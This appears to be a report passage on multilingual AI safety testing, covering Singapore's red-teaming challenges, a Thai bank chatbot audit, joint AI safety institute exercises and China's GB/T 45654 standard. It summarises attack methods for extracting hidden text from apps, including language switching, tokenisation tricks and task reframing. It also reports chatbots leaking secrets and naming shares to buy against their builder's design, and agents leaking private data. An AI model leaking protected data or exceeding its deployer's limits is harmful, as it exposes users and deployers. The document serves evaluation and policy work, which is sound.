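The second challenge avoided most of these arguments by testing something easier to judge. IMDA and Terra Systems, a technology and security company, invited more than 80 people from 14 countries, adding Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines to the original nine. The participants tested whether AI applications would reveal protected information or carry out prohibited actions. Each of the seven simulated apps, which included a chatbot, a vending machine and an invoice processor, contained a hidden piece of text, and testers scored by obtaining it. They had three hours, half for English and half for the same tasks in their own language.

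In the second challenge, a hidden text is either revealed or not, so annotators don't have to judge whether an answer is harmful. But this also means the results provide little evidence about the kind of cultural gaps the first challenge tested for.

Every tester solved at least one task in each language, but only six solved all seven tasks in both languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) sorts the attacks into four groups and gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

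| What the attack relied on | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between languages | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| The way a model breaks up text | 21.59% | 52.54% |
| Manners, authority or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Presenting the request as another task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

These rates are a better basis for comparison than the 2024 figures because they also count failed attempts. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) describes the apps as far more secure in English, but only the second group shows a gap that large. The difference in the fourth group is about one percentage point. In the third group, the apps resisted attacks better in regional languages, even though local knowledge might be expected to help an attacker most there. IMDA does not explain why.

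It also doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't tell how much of each gap is due to chance. The regional figures are averages across countries, so a team with 20 attempts would count as much as one with 500. Results by language would have been more useful, since developers have to fix problems in particular languages. Practice may also have affected the results, because the testers faced the same seven tasks twice.

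The rates do not describe typical commercial products. The organisers built one app with almost no protection and gave others ordinary software faults unrelated to language, such as weak access controls. The apps used two mid-sized open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 and a version of SEA-LION built on Gemma.

Some of the testers' observations show the effect of language more clearly than the averages do. The Vietnamese team finished its easy tasks within 30 minutes, but the same approach worked far less well on apps in other languages, such as Malay. Singaporean testers found that formal Malay translated from English was less effective than everyday Malay. A tester who used only translated English requests would therefore have judged the Malay app safer than it was.

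### One try in Khmer, 58 in English

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), a summary of the early findings, reports that one tester needed 58 attempts and 1.09 hours to get the hidden text in English, but got it on the first attempt in Khmer, Cambodia's main language.

IMDA's two accounts differ on what the tester did. In the full report, the tester asked the same general question in both languages. In the early summary, the tester used an argument about the app's instructions when writing in English, but a simple question in Khmer. If the early summary is right, part of the difference between the English and Khmer results may come from the wording.

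Luck may also have contributed to the result. In one example from the full report, a Khmer question with the same wording drew out the secret in one run and failed in another. IMDA could also choose this case from more than 80 testers and seven tasks. The result proves that one app could reveal its secret immediately in Khmer, but not that safeguards in Khmer are 58 times weaker.

### Had anyone tuned the apps for these languages?

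The accounts also conflict over how well the apps had been prepared. According to IMDA's early summary, apps tended to leak data more quickly in languages they had not been tuned for. GovInsider reported that the apps had been trained for those languages. The full report, the most detailed of the three, states that IMDA assigned models to countries based on official language support. It gives poor tuning only as one possible explanation for the weaker results.

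Some of the conflict may come from two different meanings of "tuned". A developer can train a model to read and write Khmer, and list Khmer as supported, without teaching it in Khmer what to refuse. IMDA has published nothing on how much safety training either model received in each language, so the cause is still unclear.

Whether a developer lists a language as supported affects who should pay to fix failures in it, because a developer that lists the language can hardly deny responsibility for them.

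AI Singapore maintains that regional training helps because SEA-LION's fluency in the region's languages makes the model harder to misuse in those languages, according to GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. The 2026 challenge used a SEA-LION model alongside Gemma, but IMDA did not publish separate results for the two.

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared how well SEA-LION, Gemma and other models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect. On requests about local topics in seven of the region's languages, SEA-LION scored 97.4 and Gemma 97.0. On requests to write something that might violate local customs or rules, SEA-LION scored 64.7 and Gemma 65.3. Regional training made almost no difference to this skill, though the test did not include Khmer or measure data leakage.

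### A Thai bank tests its own chatbot

Deployers can also commission tests. KBTG, the technology arm of the Thai bank Kasikornbank, has an assistant called Jingjai that answers employees' questions about insurance and benefits. KBTG entered Jingjai in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a scheme for testing AI applications, where the security company Vulcan tested it.

Many Thais switch between scripts and languages when they type, so Vulcan tested four formats: Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Latin letters. The case study, *Jingjai*, describes 1,276 test cases, one for each combination of 11 kinds of risk, 29 attack methods and the four formats. Fewer than three people at Vulcan worked on the test for about two weeks, and two people at KBTG worked on it for about four. Even if everyone worked full time, that is at most about twelve person-weeks. A small clinic may not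 be able to spare that much staff time, though a large bank easily can.

Attacks succeeded slightly more often in Thai than in English, but Vulcan published no rates and acknowledged that the sample was limited. Each format had 319 cases, too few to detect even a 5-point gap by Sabadin and colleagues' estimate, so the slight difference could be due to chance.

Attacks succeeded least often in Thai written in Latin letters. Vulcan found that this was because the assistant did not understand the text well enough, not because it was better protected. In one case in this format, the assistant still started to describe its internal workings. A developer who saw only the success rates might have concluded that this was the safest of the four formats.

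The assistant did well on widely known sensitive subjects, such as insults to the monarchy and Thailand's border dispute with Cambodia. It did worse on prejudice that favours people from Bangkok over people from rural areas. In another case, it answered a question in Thai by naming particular shares to buy, although KBTG had built it to give no advice. A bank that gives such answers could break financial rules.

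KBTG was well placed to act on all this, because it controls the assistant's instructions and filters, and it employs people who read Thai. The case study recommends stronger controls and closer monitoring, both of which Vulcan sells, but it does not record any fix or second test.

### What happened to the findings

IMDA published both of its full reports, so any developer could read them. In *Red Teaming for Trust* (Kundu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), Humane Intelligence staff also presented the 2024 challenge to researchers. IMDA's report on the 2024 challenge advised developers to hire people or organisations with the right linguistic and cultural skills, let users report problems in several languages, and tell users when a model has had little training in their language.

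AI Singapore told the Straits Times (Chia) that its developers were studying the 2024 results to improve SEA-LION, but neither of IMDA's full reports describes a fix by any developer. In its report on the first challenge, IMDA recommended further rounds of testing to track whether safeguards in each language were improving. The second challenge could not do this because it tested a different risk on different models. Anthropic has since released several generations of Claude, and the 2026 results do not show whether the newer models still produce the stereotypes that testers found in Claude 3.5.

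The 2026 report gives developers and deployers a single list of recommendations, including separate safety training for each supported language, review by native speakers, and repeated runs of the same test. It does not specify which recommendations are for developers and which are for deployers. This is a serious gap because a deployer using a closed model cannot retrain it, and the developer may never see how the finished app behaves.

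IMDA planned to turn the 2024 data into a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases. Anyone could rerun these on each new model, which would help with the problem of follow-up. Researchers at AI Singapore, Google and a Thai institute built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the best-documented regional benchmark so far. They translated one part from existing English benchmarks and created the parts about local culture themselves. The benchmark has 21,640 samples in English and seven of the region's languages, and native speakers wrote or checked all of them.

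Tasawong and colleagues also dealt with disagreement among annotators, which had been a problem in 2024. Four people judged each case in the most difficult part of the benchmark, and the researchers labelled cases without a clear majority "sensitive" rather than forcing a verdict. Annotators disagreed more about cultural matters than about general ones. For example, some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe, while others considered it unsafe.

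They tested 20 models and filters, which on average scored five to six points lower at recognising harmful requests in the regional languages than in English. For some models, the subject mattered far more than the language. OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, scored 94.9 on general requests in English and 92.3 on the same requests in the regional languages. On requests to write about things people should not do in a particular country, it scored only 65.2 even in English. This set had more borderline cases, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a drop of about 30 points suggests that translation alone would not solve the problem. But GPT-4o did very well on simpler questions about local topics.

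The *Responsible AI Benchmark* from GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, is narrower. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests specific to Singapore while acting as, for example, a careers adviser or a physics tutor.

A benchmark finds flaws but doesn't repair them. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) built filters for the region that a deployer can place around a model. Language models wrote and labelled 870,000 training examples for each of eight languages, and 32 native speakers checked 100 examples each. They found 8.24% of the sample to be low quality, with wrong labels as well as poor writing, and most of those examples were in Burmese.

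This approach needs little local expertise, which is scarce, because it uses only 3,200 human checks for nearly seven million examples. But it was least reliable in Burmese, one of the two languages in which existing filters had scored worst on the earlier benchmark. Neither the benchmark nor the new filters cover Khmer.

### Pay, access and ownership in other programmes

IMDA's reports on the challenges mention prizes but no wages. In 2026 there were "token prizes" for the three best testers in English and for the best from each country in its own language. Many of the testers came from universities and public institutes, so their employers probably paid for at least part of their time. Participants in 2024 also had to use a faulty testing platform, according to the University of Tokyo, and many thought that students and volunteers with more time should join in future.

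Unpaid or barely paid work may be reasonable for a short event where people learn a skill and meet colleagues from other countries, but it is a poor basis for the testing that models need each time a developer releases a new version. Those who benefit most from a list of model flaws in Thai or Malay include companies that could afford to pay for the work.

IMDA reported in February 2025 that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking into a similar but more detailed exercise on cultural bias in different regions of India, in languages other than Hindi. IMDA gave no details of funding, pay or access to models. One Hindi-speaking team cannot represent a country with dozens of major languages, but India's team in the 2026 challenge again tested only English and Hindi.

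The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) instead supports organisations that already work with the people affected. *Building Safer AI for All Languages* (Song, Cho and colleagues, 2026), an article by staff of UNDP and South Korea's AI safety institute, describes UNDP's support for Migrasia and 16 other groups working on AI safety. Migrasia has documented how unreliable translation can leave migrant workers more exposed to exploitation. Ushahidi, another of the groups, looks at how speakers of low-resource languages are shut out of decisions about AI, including decisions about how to report and correct its failures. Such groups see harm in people's daily lives that a tester at a half-day event would probably miss.

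UNDP's support goes towards advocacy and plans for involving communities. The article gives no budget or rates of pay and mentions no special access to developers' models. In IMDA's first challenge, developers had at least agreed to take part. A group such as Migrasia may have stronger evidence of harm but much weaker links to anyone who can retrain the model.

UNDP goes further than Singapore on data ownership. Its Local Language Accelerators, in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, help people build AI resources for their own languages. Local communities and their partners decide who owns the data and how to share any revenue from it. The Namibian project is the African counterpart to the Asian programmes, though it aims to develop language technology rather than attack existing models. Song and colleagues point out that models cannot yet be tested systematically for safety in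 most low-resource languages, because a model must first understand the language well enough for the tests to be meaningful.

A third approach is to publish the data for anyone to use. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), from Cohere's research arm, released harmful requests that people had written in eight languages. Any developer can use open data to find and fix flaws without asking permission. But developers may also train on it, which makes a good score on it weak evidence that a model is safe, and the people who wrote it have no further say in its use. Communities that keep control of their data, as in Namibia, can ask for payment or set conditions. A foreign company that sees little profit in their language may then decide not to use the data, and its model will keep the same flaws in that language.

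## Joint testing by national AI safety institutes

Singapore also tests models with other governments. Since November 2024, its safety institute has belonged to an international network of ten government-backed bodies. The network has published three joint testing exercises, each covering several languages. Unlike most of the testers in Singapore's challenges, these institutes test AI models as their main job and can repeat a test when a new model comes out. But most of them can only advise the companies whose models they test.

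### Members, absentees and a new name

The members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (July 2026). The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name in December 2025, with the UK as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

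As its new name suggests, the network develops methods for testing AI, and it does not try to get particular flaws fixed. In July 2026 it completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, on topics such as choosing benchmarks and making results comparable. AISI's summary of the guidance does not list languages among the topics. The next round will focus particularly on AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks.

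China and India, the world's two most populous countries, are not members of the network. It has still tested models in Mandarin, Hindi and Telugu, a language of southern India, using speakers from other countries. IMDA lists Concordia AI, from China, and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras as partners in its 2026 challenge, a similar project outside the network.

The United States is still a member but has reduced its role in joint testing. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which worked out each member's role from the published reports, the US institute co-led a pilot in 2024, contributed only to the cybersecurity analysis in the second exercise, and took no part in the third. In February 2026, the US standards agency wrote that the American centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026).

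The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) noted in November. This is a loss for speakers of every language, because American companies make most of the leading closed models.

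### Ten languages and two models

In the 2024 pilot, the US institute gave Meta's Llama 3.1 a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but an exam does not show what a model will refuse to do. The institutes' second exercise, in early 2025, tested safeguards directly. According to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), the exercise was meant to find out whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, and to improve how such tests are done.

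*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and results of the language tests, which Singapore and Japan led. The tests covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, and used two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. The paper calls the models Model A and Model B without revealing which is which.

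The full test had 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaking attempts (which try to make a model break its instructions), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, partly by machine, and native speakers checked them. Singapore then ran the models and sent the answers to the other institutes. An automated judge and a human annotator each decided whether an answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. If they disagreed, the human's decision counted.

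On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of it. Mandarin and Japanese also lagged, although both have plenty of training text.

Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. South Korea's institute compared the outcomes of the same attacks in Korean and English. In 98 cases the attack succeeded only in Korean, and in 29 it succeeded only in English. If language made no difference, each of these 127 cases would be equally likely to go either way. A standard test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum:

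z = (98 − 29) / √127 ≈ 6.1

Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. Some attacks may appear twice, once for each model, which makes the calculation slightly less reliable, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

The models did worse on privacy in English than in the other languages. The acceptability rate in English was about 8% below that of the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. In English, the models often gave a warning and then the help the user had asked for. They may have been better at giving useful help in English, but nobody tested this explanation.

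Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. French and English differed by only about 1% overall, but the models did 8 to 10 percentage points better in English at resisting jailbreaking and 6 to 8 points better in French on one set of privacy prompts. That set had 36 prompts, so the French advantage amounts to two or three answers per model.

Some results are hard to interpret because the models did not answer in the language of the prompt. Japan's institute found that 62% of the answers to one set of Japanese prompts were in English. An English answer may be safe, but it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards work when the model writes in Japanese, and it may be useless to the person who asked.

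Vij and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The main results come from one run per language, although the team checked a few languages for consistency. Zhang and colleagues later found that answers in low-resource languages vary more between runs, so a single run is least reliable in those languages, which most need testing. Most languages had few annotators, and Farsi had only one. The translated prompts sometimes kept English names, and the Farsi ones used formal language that people might not use with a chatbot. Canada's institute translated only part of the test into Cantonese and Farsi, leaving out jailbreaking, the category in which models did worst.

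### What later tests found

Both models are now old, and Google has released two more generations of Gemma. Newer models do not follow one simple pattern, and some of those Zhang and colleagues tested did worst in English.

The network's next exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents in nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each language, covering fraud and leaks of sensitive information. In some tasks the user wanted something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file or website contained malicious instructions, or the agent could easily send private information to the wrong person.

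A larger closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. A smaller open-weight model passed 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. These rates are far below those of the second exercise, but the two tests measured different things. An agent could fail a harmless task by refusing it or by failing to use the tools. In English, the agents did not complete about 30% of the harmless tasks, so the low pass rates partly reflect incompetence.

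The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%. This advantage appeared with the larger model but not the smaller one, and not on every type of task. With 156 tasks, a score near 46% has a margin of error of almost eight percentage points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

The institutes have published little on languages since then. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested three agents on 12 routine tasks. No agent completed all of them correctly and safely, but the two institutes designed the test to compare their separate set-ups, not languages. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the network as a whole. The network's latest published comparison of languages is therefore older than any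 of today's leading models.

### Why automated judges hold up the work

The institutes tested two models on 699 prompts in ten languages, which produced about 14,000 answers. Repeating every prompt ten times, as Zhang and colleagues did, would have produced about 140,000. People who can judge harm in Telugu or Swahili cannot read that many each time a developer releases a model, so frequent testing depends on automated judges.

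The judge in the second exercise was not reliable enough to work alone. It disagreed with human annotators in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.9% in Farsi. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. The disagreements usually occurred when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful help, because the judge often treated the warning as enough.

Japan's institute published counts for 400 Japanese answers from each model, excluding jailbreaking. The counts show that a modest rate of disagreement can hide a serious weakness.

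| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to human annotators | 81 | 30 |
| Caught by the judge | 41 | 11 |
| Missed by the judge | 40 | 19 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |

For the first model, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability in only 40 of 400 cases. But the judge missed almost half of the unacceptable answers, and for the second model it missed nearly two thirds. Most answers were acceptable, so even a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the annotators most of the time.

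Such errors also distort comparisons between languages. Let p be the share of answers that are harmful and m the share of those that the judge misses. If the judge raises no false alarms, it will report a failure rate of

p × (1 − m)

For the first model, the true rate of 20.3% was measured as 10.3%. Suppose that a model gives harmful answers 20% of the time in each of two languages, and that the judge misses 10% of them in one and 50% in the other. The measured failure rates will be 18% and 10%. The model will look much safer in the language where the judge misses more harmful answers, and a developer who trusts the judge will put its effort into the other language, even though the model fails equally often in both.

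The judge also made errors that did not come from misleading warnings. It failed to recognise a Swahili answer that opened with "Sorry, I can't" as a refusal. In Farsi, it missed refusals that came later in an answer, although Farsi speakers may find it impolite to open with a blunt refusal. It also reached different verdicts on two versions of a story about a man defending his town with illegal ammunition. The hero was called Caleb in the English version and had an Afghan name in the Farsi one. The name, the language or the wording could have caused the difference.

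Human verdicts are an imperfect standard too. Four South Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Japan's institute noted that annotators could see the judge's verdict while they worked, which may have biased their decisions towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

In the third exercise, the institutes used two automated judges instead of one and kept their verdicts off the main annotation sheet. Disagreement with humans ranged from 15% to 36% for one judge and from 23% to 41% for the other, which officially supported only English. For most kinds of task, disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. The judges had to assess a whole series of actions this time, so the higher rates do not show that judges had become worse. Automated judging was still weakest in languages where a developer is unlikely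 to have staff who can correct it.

More specific questions may help. Baek and colleagues replaced general questions about safety with 5 to 15 factual yes-or-no criteria for each task, such as whether an email contained a password-like key. This works well for data leaks. Criteria for insults or bad advice are harder to write, and someone with local knowledge would have to write them.

### Hong Kong wording, Canadian law

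Canada's part in the second exercise shows how a careful local test can still go wrong. Canada's institute tested in Cantonese, which has more than 85 million native speakers in many countries and no standard written form. The institute chose the Hong Kong variety and adapted the prompts to Hong Kong's culture, but the machine translations kept slipping into Mandarin, and a native speaker had to correct them heavily.

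The institute then judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts invalid, including one about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Eliot died in 1965, and the poem's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016. Helping someone copy it would therefore be harmless in Canada, though it could break the law in a country where copyright lasts longer.

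The difficulty was deciding whose rules applied, which no translator could have fixed. Canada's institute chose the dialect and the legal setting, and Singapore's wrote the grading guide and ran the models. Only the developers could change the models, and nobody represented Hong Kong. Using Canadian law was reasonable for protecting people in Canada, but a developer could not safely use the verdicts to decide what its model should tell someone in Hong Kong.

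The grading guide also led to inconsistent grading. One model gave usable details for making fake videos of a public figure, along with a warning. The Cantonese annotator marked the answer acceptable because the guide required it, but found the rule questionable. Annotators in other languages rejected answers that combined a warning with harmful help. Some of the differences between languages may therefore come from the annotators, although Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches with English to differences in what the models wrote.

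The models also rarely wrote in Cantonese. One answered half of the prompts entirely in English and another 42% entirely in Mandarin. Neither developer listed Cantonese as a supported language. Canada's institute considered the models' safety in Cantonese reasonably good, but it based that opinion on few Cantonese answers.

Future exercises could avoid some of this by recording which place's laws and customs the grader should apply to each prompt. The same Cantonese prompt might then need separate verdicts for Hong Kong, Malaysia and Canada. That would take more graders, and no member of the network represents Hong Kong or Malaysia.

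### What an institute can make a developer do

The exercises support part of the Frontier Model Forum's case for asking institutes to lead testing in native languages. Governments found people who could translate and grade in ten languages, including several that a developer might struggle to cover. They can also get expertise from other organisations, as Australia did from a university, its national science agency and three others.

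The language tests relied mainly on published prompts about ordinary crime, privacy and fraud, so they do not show how well the institutes' secure facilities could protect secret material on weapons. The network's membership also limits which languages it covers, and neither exercise on safeguards included Arabic, Spanish or Hausa.

An institute can take part in joint testing without gaining the means to test alone. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while the reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Kenya graded Swahili answers in the second exercise and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring method. Kenya or Canada may have preferred this arrangement, and the reports may omit some of their work. Still, an institute that finds a flaw in a model's Swahili answers needs its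 own access to the model to check a year later whether the flaw has been fixed.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would help Kenya test the harms that matter most there. It would not force a company to hand over an unreleased model or to change a released one.

Membership of the network gives an institute no power over developers, which can come only from its own country's law or, for the EU's AI Office, from European law. The AI Office is the member that most clearly has such power, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it translated or graded anything in the language exercise. In the United States, the most advanced models are tested under a voluntary framework. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework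 for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether it covered any language other than English.

The second exercise used open-weight models, which the institutes could test without asking developers for access. This is a sensible way to develop methods, and Singapore put the prompts and scoring tools online so that others can run the same test. But an institute needs the developer's permission to examine a closed model before release. If the developer refuses, an institute without legal powers can test the model only after release, when people are already using it.

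Institutes have even less influence over repairs. Vij and colleagues advise developers to train and test with material written in the languages of the countries where they offer their models, especially the languages they officially support. The advice is sound, but developers are free to ignore it. The third exercise tested a different kind of risk, so it could not show whether Mistral or Google had fixed the weaknesses found in the second exercise.

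The institutes also gave up some of the pressure they could have put on developers without any new law, because they did not publish results by model name. In the second exercise they named the two models but did not say which results belonged to which, and in the third they did not name the models. In Swahili, the two models in the second exercise differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories. A clinic in Nairobi choosing between them would want to know which did better, and so would Kenya's government. Anonymity suits an exercise meant to improve methods, and it may make companies more willing to cooperate. But an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access has a reason to keep results anonymous even when users need the names.

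## China's safety standard for generative AI services

China's internet regulator can keep a chatbot off the market until the company fixes it, while most safety institutes can only advise. Anyone who wants to offer such a service to the public in mainland China has to assess its safety and file it with the authorities. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes how to do this assessment. Under its testing method, the questions should cover every language the service supports, which is more specific than anything in the New Delhi commitments. But the standard applies a single pass mark to all languages together, so a service can pass even if it does very badly in one of them.

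### How language entered the standard

The duty to test comes from the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued with six other government bodies in July 2023. AGORA, a database of AI laws, carries a translation. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

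The Interim Measures set no pass mark or minimum number of test questions. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set both in February 2024 in a technical document, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A draft national standard followed in May 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the final version, *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November. All three versions list 31 types of risk and require at least 2,000 test questions and a pass mark of 90%.

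The drafters added languages to the rules on test questions only in the final version. The February 2024 document required several sources of training data for each language, but its rules on test questions did not mention language. The May draft, also in AGORA, added that the questions should cover text, images, audio and video. In the final version, the questions must "fully cover each language supported by the service, such as Chinese and English", as translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

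Companies that have to pass the test, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek, helped to write it alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The Frontier Model Forum's advice also comes partly from the companies it concerns, but no regulator uses that advice to decide whether a model may go on sale.

### What a recommended standard can require

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Under China's Standardization Law, companies must follow mandatory standards, while the state only encourages them to adopt recommended ones (LexisNexis China, *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2017)*, 2017). The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners describes recommended standards as generally non-mandatory but a good reference point for companies complying with the law (Chambers, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

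The introduction to GB/T 45654 states that the standard supports the filing of public services. A company could in principle prove its service safe in another way, and the February 2024 document explicitly allowed this if the company explained its method and proved that it worked. The final standard has no such clause, and in practice a company that wants approval has a strong reason to use the test that the regulator already knows.

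*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk under the pseudonym Bit Wise, gives the most detailed account of filing. It draws on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company submits its own safety assessment, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates accounts so that provincial regulators can test the model before launch. If the regulators are unhappy with the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes through several rounds.

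Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to registration or a licence. Bit Wise concludes that regulators can block a service they are not satisfied with, which makes the process much closer to a licence for the company. However, the interviews predate the final standard, and the lawyers described procedures that kept changing and differed between companies.

### Who does the testing

The provider is the first to test its service. The February 2024 document allowed it to hire an outside agency to do this instead, and required at least three senior people, including the company's legal representative, to sign any assessment done in-house. The final standard drops the signature requirement and lists outside evaluators and the authorities among those who may use the standard as a reference.

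Regulators then run their own tests. Some of the lawyers said that CAC had passed this work to outside agencies, but Bit Wise does not know which ones. The officials' questions are also secret. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that one company failed the first round for reasons unclear to it and passed after some guesswork. Such a company could not tell whether it needed to improve its model's answers on a particular subject or in a particular language.

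Chinese rules also cover what happens after launch. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model through further training or similar measures, and report to the authorities. The standard requires a new assessment after important updates and a channel for complaints, with time limits for handling them. It does not specify which languages the channel must accept, so a provider could comply with a Chinese-only form that a user who reads only Uyghur cannot fill in.

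The provider therefore has to find flaws, judge them, repair them and check the repairs, and it bears most of the cost. This divides the work much more clearly than the Frontier Model Forum or Singapore's challenges do. But "provider" means whoever offers the service, including through an API. That may be a deployer that cannot retrain the model, even though the standard lists further training among the remedies.

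Applications that call an already filed model go through a separate local registration. By the end of 2025, 435 applications or functions had completed it, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). This saves small companies from repeating expensive tests. But if a company builds a Tibetan health app on a model whose developer tested it only in Chinese and English, the app's safety in Tibetan could go untested.

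### The 31 risks and three question banks

The standard sorts the risks into five groups. For each type of risk, it sets a minimum number of questions in the main bank, from which testers draw their samples.

| Group of risks | Types | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values", from subversion to pornography | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 |
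| Violations of people's rights, such as harm to health or privacy | 7 | 20 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions (17 × 50 + 14 × 20). The provider can choose the subjects of the other 870, and must update the bank at least once a month. Companies may need far more questions in practice. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2024 that the regulator required between 20,000 and 70,000 (quoted on Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*).

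To test a model, human reviewers draw at least 1,000 questions at random and check whether the answers contain any of the 31 risks. A second test, also with at least 1,000 questions, replaces the reviewers with software such as keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort text into categories). In each test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the risks.

The pass mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it. This separates weaknesses in the model from weaknesses in the filters, as the Frontier Model Forum also recommends. If the filters work in a user's language, the user should see fewer harmful answers than the raw rate suggests.

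Two smaller question banks test refusals. One contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the other at least 500 that it should answer. Reviewers draw at least 300 questions from each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything.

A model can still fail completely on one subject with little effect on its main test score. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only 20 about harm to physical or mental health, a model could get all 20 wrong and lose about one percentage point. The same is true of languages, for which the standard sets no minimum number of questions.

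### How a service can fail in one language and pass

The 90% pass mark is in the main body of the standard, but the instruction to cover every supported language is in Appendix B, which is for reference only. A provider could therefore argue that it has met the main requirement without following the appendix on languages. A regulator could reply that the main text refers to Appendix B for how to measure the 90%. The standard does not resolve this, but a company that needs the regulator's approval probably would not want to argue about it.

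The standard also doesn't define what counts as a supported language, so a provider could avoid testing in Uyghur by leaving the language off its official list, even if the model answers in Uyghur.

Even a provider that includes every language can pass with a very weak one, because Appendix B pools the results. Suppose a service supports ten languages, each with an equal share of the questions. If 95% of its answers pass in nine languages and 45% pass in the tenth, its overall rate is

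(9 × 95% + 45%) / 10 = 90%

In a sample of 1,000 questions, that would mean five bad answers in each of the nine stronger languages and 55 in the tenth. The service would just pass, even though more than half of its answers in the tenth language contained a listed risk.

The less a language appears in the sample, the worse the service can do in it. If a language makes up a share w of the questions, the lowest pass rate it can have while the service still reaches 90% overall is

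1 − 0.10 / w

or zero when w is 10% or less. A language with half of the questions cannot fall below 80%, and one with a fifth cannot fall below 50%. A language with a tenth of the questions or fewer can fail every one. A provider that tests mainly in Chinese, with a few questions in other languages, has therefore shown almost nothing about those other languages.

A larger question bank can make this worse. If ten of 2,000 questions are in Uyghur, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about five of them. If ten of 20,000 are in Uyghur, a sample of 1,000 has about a 60% chance of containing none. A company that adds thousands of Chinese questions to satisfy the regulator therefore makes the sample less likely to include any Uyghur questions, unless it also adds more Uyghur questions.

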